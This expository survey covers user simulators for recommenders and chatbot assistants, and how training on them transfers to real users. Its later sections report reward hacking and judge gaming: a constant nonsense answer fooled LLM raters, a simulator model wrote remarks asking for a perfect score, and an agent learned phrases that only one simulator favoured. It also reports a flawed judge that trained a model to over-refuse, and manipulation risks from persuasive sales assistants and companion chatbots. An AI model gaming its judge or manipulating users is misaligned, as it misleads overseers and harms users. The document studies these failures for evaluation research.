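Many recommender simulators start from a table of past ratings or clicks, with a row for each user and a column for each item. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) uses a public Yahoo dataset in which 15,400 users gave about 300,000 ratings to 1,000 items, which fills only 2% of the table. A model predicts the missing ratings from patterns in the known ones, and a simple rule turns the predictions into behaviour. In this paper, simulated users click on an item if its predicted rating is above 3 out of 5 and skip it otherwise.

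The known 2% is far from a random sample, because people tend to rate things they like and things that are already popular. In the Yahoo logs, 24.6% of ratings were the maximum of 5. When 5,400 of the users rated items picked at random, only 2.6% of their ratings were 5s.

Predictions are least reliable for items that the old system seldom showed, because these have few ratings, which may come from unusually keen users. The same gaps distort the results when developers test a recommender directly on old logs. Tian and Ekstrand (2020, *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*) found in simulations that missing data sometimes made a recommender that only suggested popular items look better than one with perfect knowledge of each user's tastes.

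Suppose 20 out of 100 users would give an item 5 stars and the other 80 would give it 1 star, for a true average of 1.8. If half the fans and 5% of the others leave a rating, the log contains ten 5s and four 1s. Their average is 3.9, so in a simulator fitted to this log, a typical simulated user may click on an item that most real users dislike.

Huang and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to the kinds of rating that are less likely to be logged. If P is the probability that a rating is logged and δ is the model's error on it, the developer fits the model by minimising the sum of δ/P instead of the sum of δ. In the example, each 5 then counts as two people and each 1 as twenty, which restores the 20 fans, the 80 others and the average rating of 1.8.

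However, the developer has to estimate P, which *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) describes as hard. The corrected average is also sensitive to chance, because one extra 1-star rating counts as twenty. If the old system never showed an item, there is no rating to weight.

### A logging bias that reached the policy

Huang and colleagues built one simulator with this correction and one without, and trained a recommender on each by reinforcement learning. On the Yahoo data, the correction raised the accuracy of predicted clicks on randomly chosen items from 76% to 89%. The recommender in the uncorrected simulator collected more clicks during training. But when the researchers tested both recommenders in a third simulator, which they had built from the random ratings, the one trained with the correction did better in most tests. The uncorrected simulator's users liked too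 many things, which inflated its recommender's clicks during training and led it to learn worse recommendations.

The correction did not always help. In one Yahoo test, the recommenders could choose only from the ten or so items each user had actually rated, and the difference between them was not significant. In artificial data with mild bias, the correction made the recommender slightly worse over ten recommendations.

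No live users took part in the final comparison. In the version of the Yahoo test that let the recommenders choose freely, the third simulator had to predict about 99% of the ratings it supplied. Few researchers can make even this check. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) lists only two known public datasets with ratings of randomly chosen items, and the one besides Yahoo's covers 290 users.

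### Virtual Taobao

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, built a simulator of Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao to train the search engine that decides which products customers see. Alibaba could collect random data on its own site, so they first showed some real customers results from a random policy and recorded about 400 million interactions. This reduced the problem of rarely shown items but gave those customers worse search results.

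They built the simulated customers in two stages:

1. One neural network generated customers with search requests, while another tried to tell them from real ones. The generator improved by fooling the other network. On its own, this method mostly produced the commonest kinds of customer, so the researchers also rewarded variety and a realistic mix of customer types.
2. The simulated customers then learned whether to buy, turn the page or leave. Another network judged how real each interaction looked, and the customers' reward depended on its judgement. The researchers trained an imitation of the search engine at the same time, so that the customers would learn to respond to different engines and not just the one in the logs.

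A new search engine then trained on these customers, earning one point for each purchase. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily overfit to Virtual Taobao, doing well there but poorly on the real site. The simulator was most accurate for policies similar to the old one, but such policies could improve only slightly on it.

Their remedy was to limit unusual actions. Each action a is a list of numbers that determines how the engine ranks products, and its norm, ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Most actions in the historical data had a small norm. The action norm constraint therefore reduces the reward r for actions with a large one:

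r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

With the researchers' settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action with a norm of up to 0.01 keeps its full reward, while one with a norm of 1.01 keeps half. On the real site, the engine trained with this constraint always sold more than the one trained without it. This is good evidence that penalising unfamiliar actions can improve transfer, although the norm is a crude measure of familiarity because a small action can still be unlike anything in the logs.

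Shi and colleagues also compared the new engine with two engines trained on the logs without a simulator. Real customers bought something on 10.1% of the new engine's result pages, against 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and its revenue was more than 2% higher. So a policy trained on simulated customers did work on real ones. The researchers don't give margins of error for these purchase rates. They also compare the new engine with the other two, not with what the simulator predicted for it, so the results don't give a transfer ratio.

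The advantage may not last, either. Shi and colleagues tested their engine in other simulators fitted to data from a day, a week and a month later. Its purchase rate fell over time, but more slowly than that of an engine trained on simulated customers that copied recorded behaviour. After a month, the second engine did worse than random results.

Virtual Taobao would be a poor test of manipulation, even though it helped to improve sales. Its customers, like the simulated customer in the hypothetical online shop, have no clock. Real purchase rates change over the day, and Shi and colleagues could reproduce this only by building twelve simulators from twelve parts of a day's data. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also criticises Virtual Taobao because the engine's actions have no effect on what the customer does in the next round. An engine would gain nothing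 in this simulator by gradually wearing customers down, so a test there could be falsely reassuring. The live test doesn't show whether the engine manipulated customers either, because it counted purchases and not whether customers were later happy with them.

### Training on many simulators

Because no single simulator will match real users, *Sim2Rec* (2023) trains a recommender on a set of simulators that represent different ways users might respond. The recommender learns to infer a user's pattern from their reactions and adapt to it, much like the robot policies with memory. For the ride-hailing company DiDi, the researchers used 15 learned simulators and, like Shi and colleagues, restricted unusual actions. They also ran a live test on DiDi's platform.

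*Sim2Rec* aims to increase long-term engagement, which makes it more relevant to manipulation than Virtual Taobao. But if all 15 simulators learn from the same company's records, they may share omissions.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from such simulators. *KuaiSim*, which presents a newer simulator, criticises existing ones for simplifying users' feedback and matching real data poorly, and notes that simulators are difficult to evaluate. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) in effect argues that the alternatives are worse. The usual approach measures how well items match users' past choices, which ignores most of a recommender's effects on people over time. Simulation is one of very few ways to study those effects. That is a good reason to use simulators in research, but not to believe a particular result without a live check.

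### Automated accounts on YouTube

Tests of harm on YouTube have used a much simpler simulated user. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create automated accounts that watch videos and follow recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top one. Using the real recommender is a great advantage, but the accounts have no tastes, never get bored and cannot be persuaded.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies of YouTube. Haroon and colleagues ran an audit with 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Brown and colleagues had real people log into their own accounts but choose recommendations according to instructions. They found a modest correlation between participants' politics and the average slant of their recommendations,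 and also found that YouTube's recommendations to everyone leaned centre-right.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, object that these audits don't show what the recommender causes. Suppose an account with a far-right viewing history follows recommendations, and 30% of the videos it watches are far-right. If a real person with the same history would have chosen 50% without any recommendations, the recommender is making that person's viewing more moderate. An audit would miss this effect because it measures only the 30%.

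### Bots that start from real histories

To provide the missing comparison, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the browsing records of 87,988 people in the United States, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long. Thirty-two histories were centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right news. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the histories in their sample, so a random selection would have included hardly any.

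For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one took a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times per history, for 1,304 runs in total, and scored each video by the politics of its channel.

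On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist histories and largest for the histories with the most far-right content. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so twenty more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where scores above 0.16 count as far-right. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the accounts watched more of them. An additional experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

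In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching a centrist person's videos. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos.

Sock-puppet audits and the study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues can both be right about YouTube's recommendations. YouTube may offer a far-right viewer more far-right videos than it offers other people, but fewer than that viewer would choose. The study has better evidence about who is responsible, because it compares the recommendations with what a real person watched.

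Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between a person's viewing and the recommendations as the person's own preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. If YouTube had spent a year changing someone's tastes, as recommenders learned to do in the simulated studies of preference shifts, they would attribute the result to the viewer. They cite studies that followed real viewers for months and found no average increase in consumption of radical videos, which makes the worry less serious for typical viewers but doesn't rule out an effect on a few.

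The researchers also point out that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so their results cannot show whether earlier accusations were true. The records cover only desktop computers, and the accounts squeezed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Experiments with real viewers

A bot can record what YouTube recommends, but not whether the videos change anyone's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. In the 2023 version, which had three experiments and 7,851 participants, people answered a survey and returned a week later to a website that looked like YouTube. They were shown a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, continuing for up to five videos. Afterwards they answered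 another survey.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two recommenders, both adapted from YouTube's real recommendations. The slanted one mostly offered videos from the same political side as the last video, while the balanced one offered an equal mix. The recommender affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but the more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Since the slanted recommender was more one-sided than YouTube's own, the result is also some evidence of what a more extreme algorithm would do in one session.

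This is the strongest YouTube evidence on persuasion, because real people chose the videos and were randomly assigned a recommender. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible groups, and that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

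Even 9,000 participants may be too few to reveal an effect on a small minority. If slanted recommendations shifted 2% of people by 10 points on a 100-point opinion scale, the average would move by 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically make the averages of two groups of 4,500 people differ by about 0.4 points.

The choice of outcome matters too. An experiment on the social network X did change how people felt about their political opponents. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain explains the result by saying that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas changing how much hostility it contains has a measurable effect. The experiment took place at the height of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects, so the effect may be smaller at other times. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from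 slanted videos to every kind of influence a recommender might learn.

The experiments with real viewers cast some doubt on simulations in which tastes change quickly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers could become much more partisan within 30 recommendations, whereas Liu and colleagues found no detectable change in real people's opinions after up to five videos. The two results don't yield a transfer ratio, because the first concerns clicks and the second concerns opinions, and because the recommender in the simulation had learned when to show each article, while the slanted one in the experiments followed a fixed rule. A direct test would be to show real partisans a series of articles from the opposing side and measure whether they then clicked more on articles from their own side.

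## Assistants trained on simulated users and then tried on people

Researchers ran into failed transfer in games before they studied it in chatbots. In the video game Overcooked, two players have to prepare and serve food in a shared kitchen without getting in each other's way. As Suh and colleagues recount, Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and others tested in 2019 how well AI players cooperate with people in this game. AI players that had practised with other learning programs did worse with people, because such programs can settle on conventions that a human partner doesn't know. AI players that had practised with a model imitating recorded human play were better partners for people. In at least three experiments from 2026, researchers ran a similar test on language-model assistants, training them on simulated users and then letting people try them.

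### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, and varied only the simulated user that each copy practised with. They compared four simulated users, all built on the same larger model:

- Basic role-playing: the model receives an aim, such as shortening a text, and instructions to act like a person who is often vague and sometimes makes mistakes.
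- Role-playing with a real opening: the first message comes from a real conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- Role-playing with personalities: the first message is again real, but the model also receives a randomly chosen manner, such as being impatient or making a lot of typing errors.
- Fine-tuned: the first message is real, and a model trained on the human side of about 269,000 chatbot conversations writes the rest.

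Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models scored the assistant's helpfulness, and their average score was the reward. These models had access to the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer. The assistant therefore couldn't earn points just by getting a simulated user to sound pleased. This makes the setup a milder test of exploitation than Williams and colleagues' experiments, where the reward came from a model judging from the user's point of view.

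Training on the basic role-playing user raised the assistant's average reward with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person saw replies from two unlabelled assistants side by side, picked the better reply and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. The researchers tested the untrained assistant and two of the trained ones.

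| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on basic role-playing, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user, against trained on basic role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The first interval is consistent with a small benefit, but a developer who saw the reward rise by 20 points would have expected a much larger one. We can't calculate a transfer ratio, because the judges' points and people's choices are on different scales.

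The assistant did learn from role-playing users. Participants often praised its complete drafts and clean structure, but they also often complained that it was stiff and used too many bullet points. The 50.6% therefore seems to be an average of changes that people liked and changes that they didn't. Participants described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user as more personal and more attentive to context, although it tended to lose when they wanted something short.

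The choice of writing tasks may have helped the fine-tuned simulated user. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot users. The advantage of fine-tuning over basic role-playing was largest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. They suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on solving the problem rather than handling the user. Selling is presumably closer to creative writing in this respect, so the choice of simulator should matter a good deal in a test of manipulation.

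### Bigger simulators, and no simulator at all

On WildBench, each assistant writes the last reply in a real conversation, and three language models that took no part in the training check it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with a basic role-playing user won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained assistant. Making the role-playing user more realistic raised this to 59.9% with a real opening and 61.3% with personalities added, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4%.

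A larger role-playing model didn't close the gap either. When Suh and colleagues rebuilt the role-playing user with personalities on a newer model more than twice the size, the win rate went from 61.3% to 63.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. With fine-tuned users, the win rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Their explanation is that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human messages it is trained on. The results fit this explanation, but no people tried the assistants trained on the larger simulators. WildBench gave the two assistants that people did try higher win rates than people did, so the 75.0% may be too high as well.

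Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. They took real conversations, stopped each one after a user's message, and rewarded the assistant for its next reply, using the same judges as before. On WildBench, this assistant did about as well as the one trained on the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3% of comparisons between them. It beat all three assistants trained on role-playing users, with win rates between 57.3% and 63.0%.

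WildBench suits this simpler method because both involve a single reply to a real conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, a small gain for a training run that used eight graphics processors for about three days. There is still a reason to simulate whole conversations when testing for manipulation, because an assistant rewarded one reply at a time can't learn a tactic that only works several messages later.

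Fine-tuned simulated users have flaws of their own. They sometimes repeat their previous message word for word, so Suh and colleagues added a check that makes the model try again when this happens. The researchers also warn that covariate shift during training may let an assistant exploit the simulator's mistakes. As one remedy, they suggest starting from a point in a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, so errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way gets less practice at anything that takes more turns, such as asking questions first and using the answers later.

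### When simulated users all respond alike

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, attribute failed transfer to what they call simulator collapse. A language model playing a user tends to repeat its most typical response, even when many others are possible. An assistant trained against it learns a narrow strategy suited to that response, which works poorly on other simulators and on real users.

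Suppose 95% of the online shop's simulated customers hesitate because of the price, compared with 40% of its real ones. The rest have other worries, such as whether the product will last. An assistant that immediately offers a discount persuades half of the customers who worry about price and 5% of the others. An assistant that first asks what the worry is persuades 40% of all customers.

| Strategy | Sales to simulated customers | Sales to real customers |
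|---|---|---|
| Offer a discount immediately | 48% | 23% |
| Ask about the worry first | 40% | 40% |

Training picks the discount, which does 17 percentage points worse than asking first when used with people. The artifact is in how often each response occurs. A reviewer who read the conversations one at a time would find nothing odd, because each simulated customer behaves like a real one. The simulator's frequencies don't have to be exact. Asking first scores higher, and training picks it, as long as fewer than about 78% of simulated customers worry about the price.

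The first of Yu and colleagues' two remedies, verbalized sampling, changes how the simulator chooses a reply. The model lists possible replies with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random. In the shop, the model might give a concern about price 50%, doubts about quality 30% and a wish to think it over 20%, which would make the replies varied enough. The other remedy, co-training, has the assistant practise with a population of simulated users that also keep learning, so it can't adapt to the habits of any single one.

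Yu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling and co-training on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which one party tries to persuade the other to give money to charity; τ²-bench, which covers customer service; and CooperBench. With simulated users that the assistant had not trained on, verbalized sampling raised success by up to 9% over training with a single simulator, and co-training by up to 14%. Those figures are the largest gains, not averages, so a developer shouldn't expect as much on every task. The researchers also report a similar gain in a study with real users, which is the more important result.

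The Overcooked research is a reason to be careful with co-training. Programs that practised in populations had many different partners but could still develop conventions that people did not share. If simulated users learn alongside an assistant, something has to keep them behaving like people, or the whole population may drift away from human behaviour.

Simulator collapse can cause a false alarm, and checking that alarm on people can then falsely reassure a careful developer. The developer might try the assistant's trick on volunteers, see it fail and conclude that the training method produces nothing dangerous. But the narrow strategy failed because the training was poor, and the same method with more varied simulated users might have produced an assistant that can persuade people.

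### More realistic personalities

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to create varied simulated users without writing their personalities by hand. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates instructions for simulated customers, such as to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer one question at a time. After each round, the researchers run conversations with these customers and describe each customer's behaviour with 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the customer pushes back.

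They score the program in two ways. A classifier estimates how likely each customer is to be human, and a coverage score rewards a small value of

error = (average distance from each real person to the nearest simulated customer) + (average distance from each simulated customer to the nearest real person)

The first average is large if the simulated customers leave out some kinds of people, and the second is large if some simulated customers don't resemble any real person. The researchers added the coverage score partly because a program that only has to fool a classifier may exploit the classifier's errors and produce unnatural customers that it labels as human. An assistant can exploit flaws in a simulated user in the same way.

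When 16 people read retail conversations without knowing their source, they took the new simulated customers for humans 80.4% of the time. The figure was 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard role-playing customer.

The researchers then trained two customer-service agents from the same model, Gemma-4-31B, on equal amounts of data. One learned from successful conversations with the standard simulated customer, and the other from a mixture that included conversations with the new simulated customers. Both agents learned by imitating good conversations, not through reinforcement learning, so they did not search for whatever raised a score. Thirty-six people held 239 chats with the agents about retail and airline tasks, such as exchanging an order, without knowing which agent was which.

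| Result with real people | Standard customers only | With the new customers |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought it was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent took an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a 23% relative increase in success, which is 6.9 percentage points in absolute terms. If the chats were split about evenly between the agents, chance would typically produce a difference of around 6 points, so the raw success rates are weak evidence. When the researchers adjust for the task, the odds of success are about twice as high with the new customers, compared with 1.4 times in the raw figures. The evidence for an improvement therefore depends quite heavily on that adjustment, although the drop in unwanted actions also supports it.

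These participants also differed somewhat from ordinary customers. They had no real order to exchange, and a language model followed each chat and showed them cards suggesting what to do next. The cards kept them on task without giving them a script, but may have made them behave a little more like simulated users.

With both agents, participants believed the task was complete far more often than it was, so training on their impressions would have rewarded many failures.

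### Other simulators as a substitute for people

Trials with people are expensive, so several groups test an assistant on simulated users that it did not train with. Suh and colleagues suggest this as a practical substitute for a human test. Their results, given in points out of 100, include tests with a second fine-tuned simulated user that they built from more recent conversations and kept out of training.

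| Tested with | Untrained | Trained on basic role-playing | Trained on role-playing with personalities | Trained on the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are only comparable within a row, because some simulated users are easier to help than others. In the first row, the three trained assistants look equally good. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with, as earlier studies did, would see no problem. In the last row, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user scores almost ten points higher than the one trained on basic role-playing. The gap between assistants also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned user went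 on, which suggests that unfamiliar messages cause more trouble the longer an assistant faces them.

The cross-simulator test identified the assistant that people preferred, but it greatly overrated the one trained on basic role-playing. That assistant scored about 12 points above the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulated users, yet people had no preference between the two. A developer relying on the table would have released it as a clear improvement. People tried only three of the assistants, so there is very little evidence of how reliable the test is in general as a substitute for human users.

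Yu and colleagues' results are more encouraging because the gains appeared with both unfamiliar simulators and real users. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the agent trained with the new customers also did better with both people and four deliberately difficult simulated customers.

Some recent work relies heavily on simulated users in place of people. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) presents a simulated user trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Assistants trained with it in eight environments did better than assistants trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. That is a wide range of tests, but the paper's conclusion that training with *MIMESIS* transfers is based on those nine simulators, so it has not yet met the standard of testing with people that the Overcooked researchers set in 2019.

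Nine simulators also provide fewer than nine independent checks if they share a weakness. For example, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares six persuaders, one of which offers only trivial arguments, on three simulated targets. Two of the targets are language models, and the third uses a Bayesian network, an explicit model of how a person's beliefs depend on one another. The trivial persuader ranked second with one language model, first with the other and last with the network. A developer who checked one language model's result against the other's would have found apparent confirmation that trivial arguments work.

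### Three causes of failed transfer

An assistant can score well in simulation and then disappoint with people for at least three reasons. It may have exploited an artifact, as the shop's assistant did with its repeated phrase. It may have learned nothing useful because the simulated users never presented the difficulties that people do. (A customer who always explains exactly what they want gives an assistant no practice at finding out.) Or it may have overfitted to the judge that gives the reward, for example by writing long answers because the judge scores them higher. Each problem needs a different remedy, so repairing the simulated users will help little if the fault is in the judge.

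Training against an automated judge can distort simulated users as well as assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained simulated users to score well with such a judge. The scores improved, but the models became worse at predicting what real people had said.

The Overcooked result is the clearest case of exploiting an artifact. The AI players had learned to depend on conventions that only their training partners followed, and their reward came from the game itself, so they could not have earned it by pleasing a judge.

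Suh and colleagues used the same judges for every assistant, so the judges alone can't explain why one simulated user produced a better assistant than another. Training without a simulator also worked well with those judges, so their scores contained useful information. But the judges may have contributed to the poor result for basic role-playing. The 12 points that carried over to other simulators and not to people appear to come from the training judges, and an automated judge might reward the tidy, bullet-heavy style that participants disliked. The experiment also doesn't show whether the assistant exploited an artifact or learned nothing useful. Suh and colleagues favour a mixture of the two, in which the assistant adapted to a narrow range of cooperative behaviour without experiencing anything else.

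Yu and colleagues' first remedy, verbalized sampling, isolates the effect of variety fairly well because it changes how a simulator chooses its replies but not what the assistant is rewarded for. They interpret the failure as the assistant exploiting the simulator's most common response. They also found that the assistant's strategies became less varied under single-simulator training but stayed varied under both remedies, which supports this interpretation.

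The persona study is mostly about how useful practice with simulated users is. Its agents learned by imitating successful conversations, so they had little opportunity to learn to exploit the simulator's artifacts or please a judge. But people did not try an untrained version of the agent, so we can't tell whether practice with the standard simulated customer helped less or not at all.

A more direct way to separate the causes would be to measure the assistant's improvement over its untrained version in four sets of scores:

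| | The training judge scores | People score |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations with simulated users** | The improvement seen in training | Shrinks if the judge is at fault |
| **Conversations with real users** | Shrinks if the simulated users are at fault | The improvement that matters |

Suh and colleagues measured the top-left and bottom-right cells. Filling in the other two would take less work: people would rate some simulated conversations, and the training judge would score the conversations that participants already held. If the simulated users turn out to be the problem, the developer can then look at how the assistant behaves with real people. An assistant that keeps trying tactics that worked on the simulated users has probably exploited an artifact, while one that behaves much as it did before training has probably learned nothing useful.

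The reward in the online shop is a count of sales, so there is no judge to overfit to, and any failure with real customers must come from the simulated ones. If the assistant failed because it learned a phrase that works on no real customer, the alarm was false. But it may have failed because it never had to deal with a customer who resisted, which is likely if the simulated customers were as willing as those in Chen's study. In that case, it may be harmless at release only because it is inexperienced, and real sales will give it the practice it lacked in simulation.

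## Stress tests that search user models for implausible weaknesses

A developer can find flaws in simulated users before an assistant disappoints real people. Training tends to find a simulator's errors, so the developer can use it as a test. They train a policy to move the simulated user as far as possible, look at how it succeeded, and ask whether a person would have responded the same way. Dann and colleagues also use a policy to look for errors, but theirs collects data from the real environment throughout. A stress test searches in the simulator alone and involves people only at the end, to judge a short list of strategies.

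### How vision researchers do it

The most complete examples come from research on human vision. Computer models recognise ordinary pictures of digits almost perfectly, so ordinary pictures can't show which model sees most like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images on which two models disagree. Their program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until, for instance, model A is confident that the image contains a 7 and no 3, while model B is confident of the opposite. It tries to maximise

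score = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to a 7 being in the image. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only when all four are. Whatever people then see in the image counts against at least one of the models. The search itself needs no correct answers, so the researchers have to consult people only once, at the end.

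In the experiment with digits, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones, and the researchers compared their answers with those of nine models. Many of the images looked meaningless to people, although both models classified them as digits with high confidence. The model that best predicted people's answers overall had learned what each digit looks like, rather than just how to sort digits. But it predicted answers on the ordinary images less well than models that had only learned to sort, so a researcher who used only those images would have passed it over. No model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's average answers did.

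Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for images and sounds that a model can't tell apart. They took a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, and adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity inside the model. If the model ignores only what people ignore, people should also see a dog in the resulting image, called a model metamer. The researchers tested ten vision models by asking people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the models' last stages, although the models recognised these metamers as easily as the original images. Some of the models ranked at the top of a benchmark for predicting brain activity.

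Other models usually failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. This suggests that a second user simulator can expose many of the first one's peculiarities before any people are involved. Feather and colleagues point out that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may pass and still react to differences that people ignore.

Later metamer research, such as *MAME*, includes people's feedback in the search. This is harmless when people are shown pictures, but it would be harmful if they were subjected to sales pressure.

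### Raters who reward nonsense

A language model that rates replies in place of a person is a very simple user simulator, whose only response is a rating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) fooled such raters with a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request. On one popular benchmark, where a version of GPT-4 chooses the better of two replies, the program won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. It also got top scores on two other benchmarks. The researchers optimised the answer without access to the benchmarks' requests, so it exploited the judge rather than the questions. They didn't test their assumption that people would never prefer such an answer, but it is hard to dispute.

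Judges have improved since then, though unevenly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that newer general-purpose models still accepted some nearly empty answers as correct, while judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that fine-tuning made most judges more robust but made one small judge worse. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) argues that a judge can behave well on null tests and still fail to give useful verdicts, so developers need separate evidence for each.

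Training against a judge can also reveal new tricks. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a language model, trained to simulate people in social situations, that sometimes inserted remarks into the dialogue saying the relationship deserved a perfect score instead of interacting better. The researchers added a detector and a penalty, which reduced the detected rate from around 20–25% to almost zero. That figure would not include subtler tricks that the detector misses.

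Even a very narrow error by a judge can shape what a model learns. Yue and Eric A. (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. When the researchers changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, which is a reason to search for a simulator's weaknesses by training against it.

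Simulators that hold whole conversations have similar weaknesses. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two agents, one trained with a simulated user that nearly always gave its most likely reply and the other with a more varied simulated user. The first agent earned more reward, and sooner, but became worse at the actual tasks. The researchers infer that it had learned which phrases got favourable responses from that particular simulated user.

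### Users who tell a chatbot everything

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated users who confide too easily in chatbots that offer emotional companionship. If a simulated user answers every question, a chatbot can score well by asking many questions, even if it has given the user no reason to trust it.

To measure this, the researchers had each simulated person talk to a considerate companion and to one that did things likely to upset that person. They took the share of simulated people who revealed their feelings only to the considerate companion and subtracted the share who revealed them only to the upsetting one. When a large language model without special training played the simulated people, the difference was only 0.09 in Chinese and 0.14 in English, so the companion's behaviour hardly affected whether they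 opened up. In about a third of the conversations with the upsetting companion, they revealed their deepest vulnerabilities.

Their remedy is a disclosure gate, a rule that lets the simulated user reveal more only when the companion has earned it. The gate has five levels:

1. The conversation has begun.
2. The companion has asked a relevant question, or the topic has come up naturally.
3. The user has felt heard.
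4. The user has felt safe.
5. The user has come to trust the companion deeply.

The simulated user can share facts at the first two levels, feelings at the next two, and deep vulnerabilities only at the last. A companion can't get past the second level just by asking questions, because the third requires it to describe the user's feelings accurately without judging them. If the companion lectures the user, the level drops by one and the user becomes guarded about the subject.

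Simulated users trained on invented conversations that followed the gate scored 0.53 in Chinese and 0.68 in English, while a version trained only on real conversations scored 0.08. One likely reason is that the companion behaved well in only 2.28% of the rated real conversations, which left few examples of earned trust to learn from.

The gate matches real people only in part. In real conversations, people revealed deeper material more often after the companion had earned it, but the gate did not reliably predict how much they revealed in the end. Liu and colleagues also note that people can be less inhibited with an AI than with another person, so some readiness to confide in a chatbot may be a real susceptibility. The researchers found openness in the simulated users that training could exploit, but they did not train a companion to exploit it.

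### A protocol for testing a user simulator

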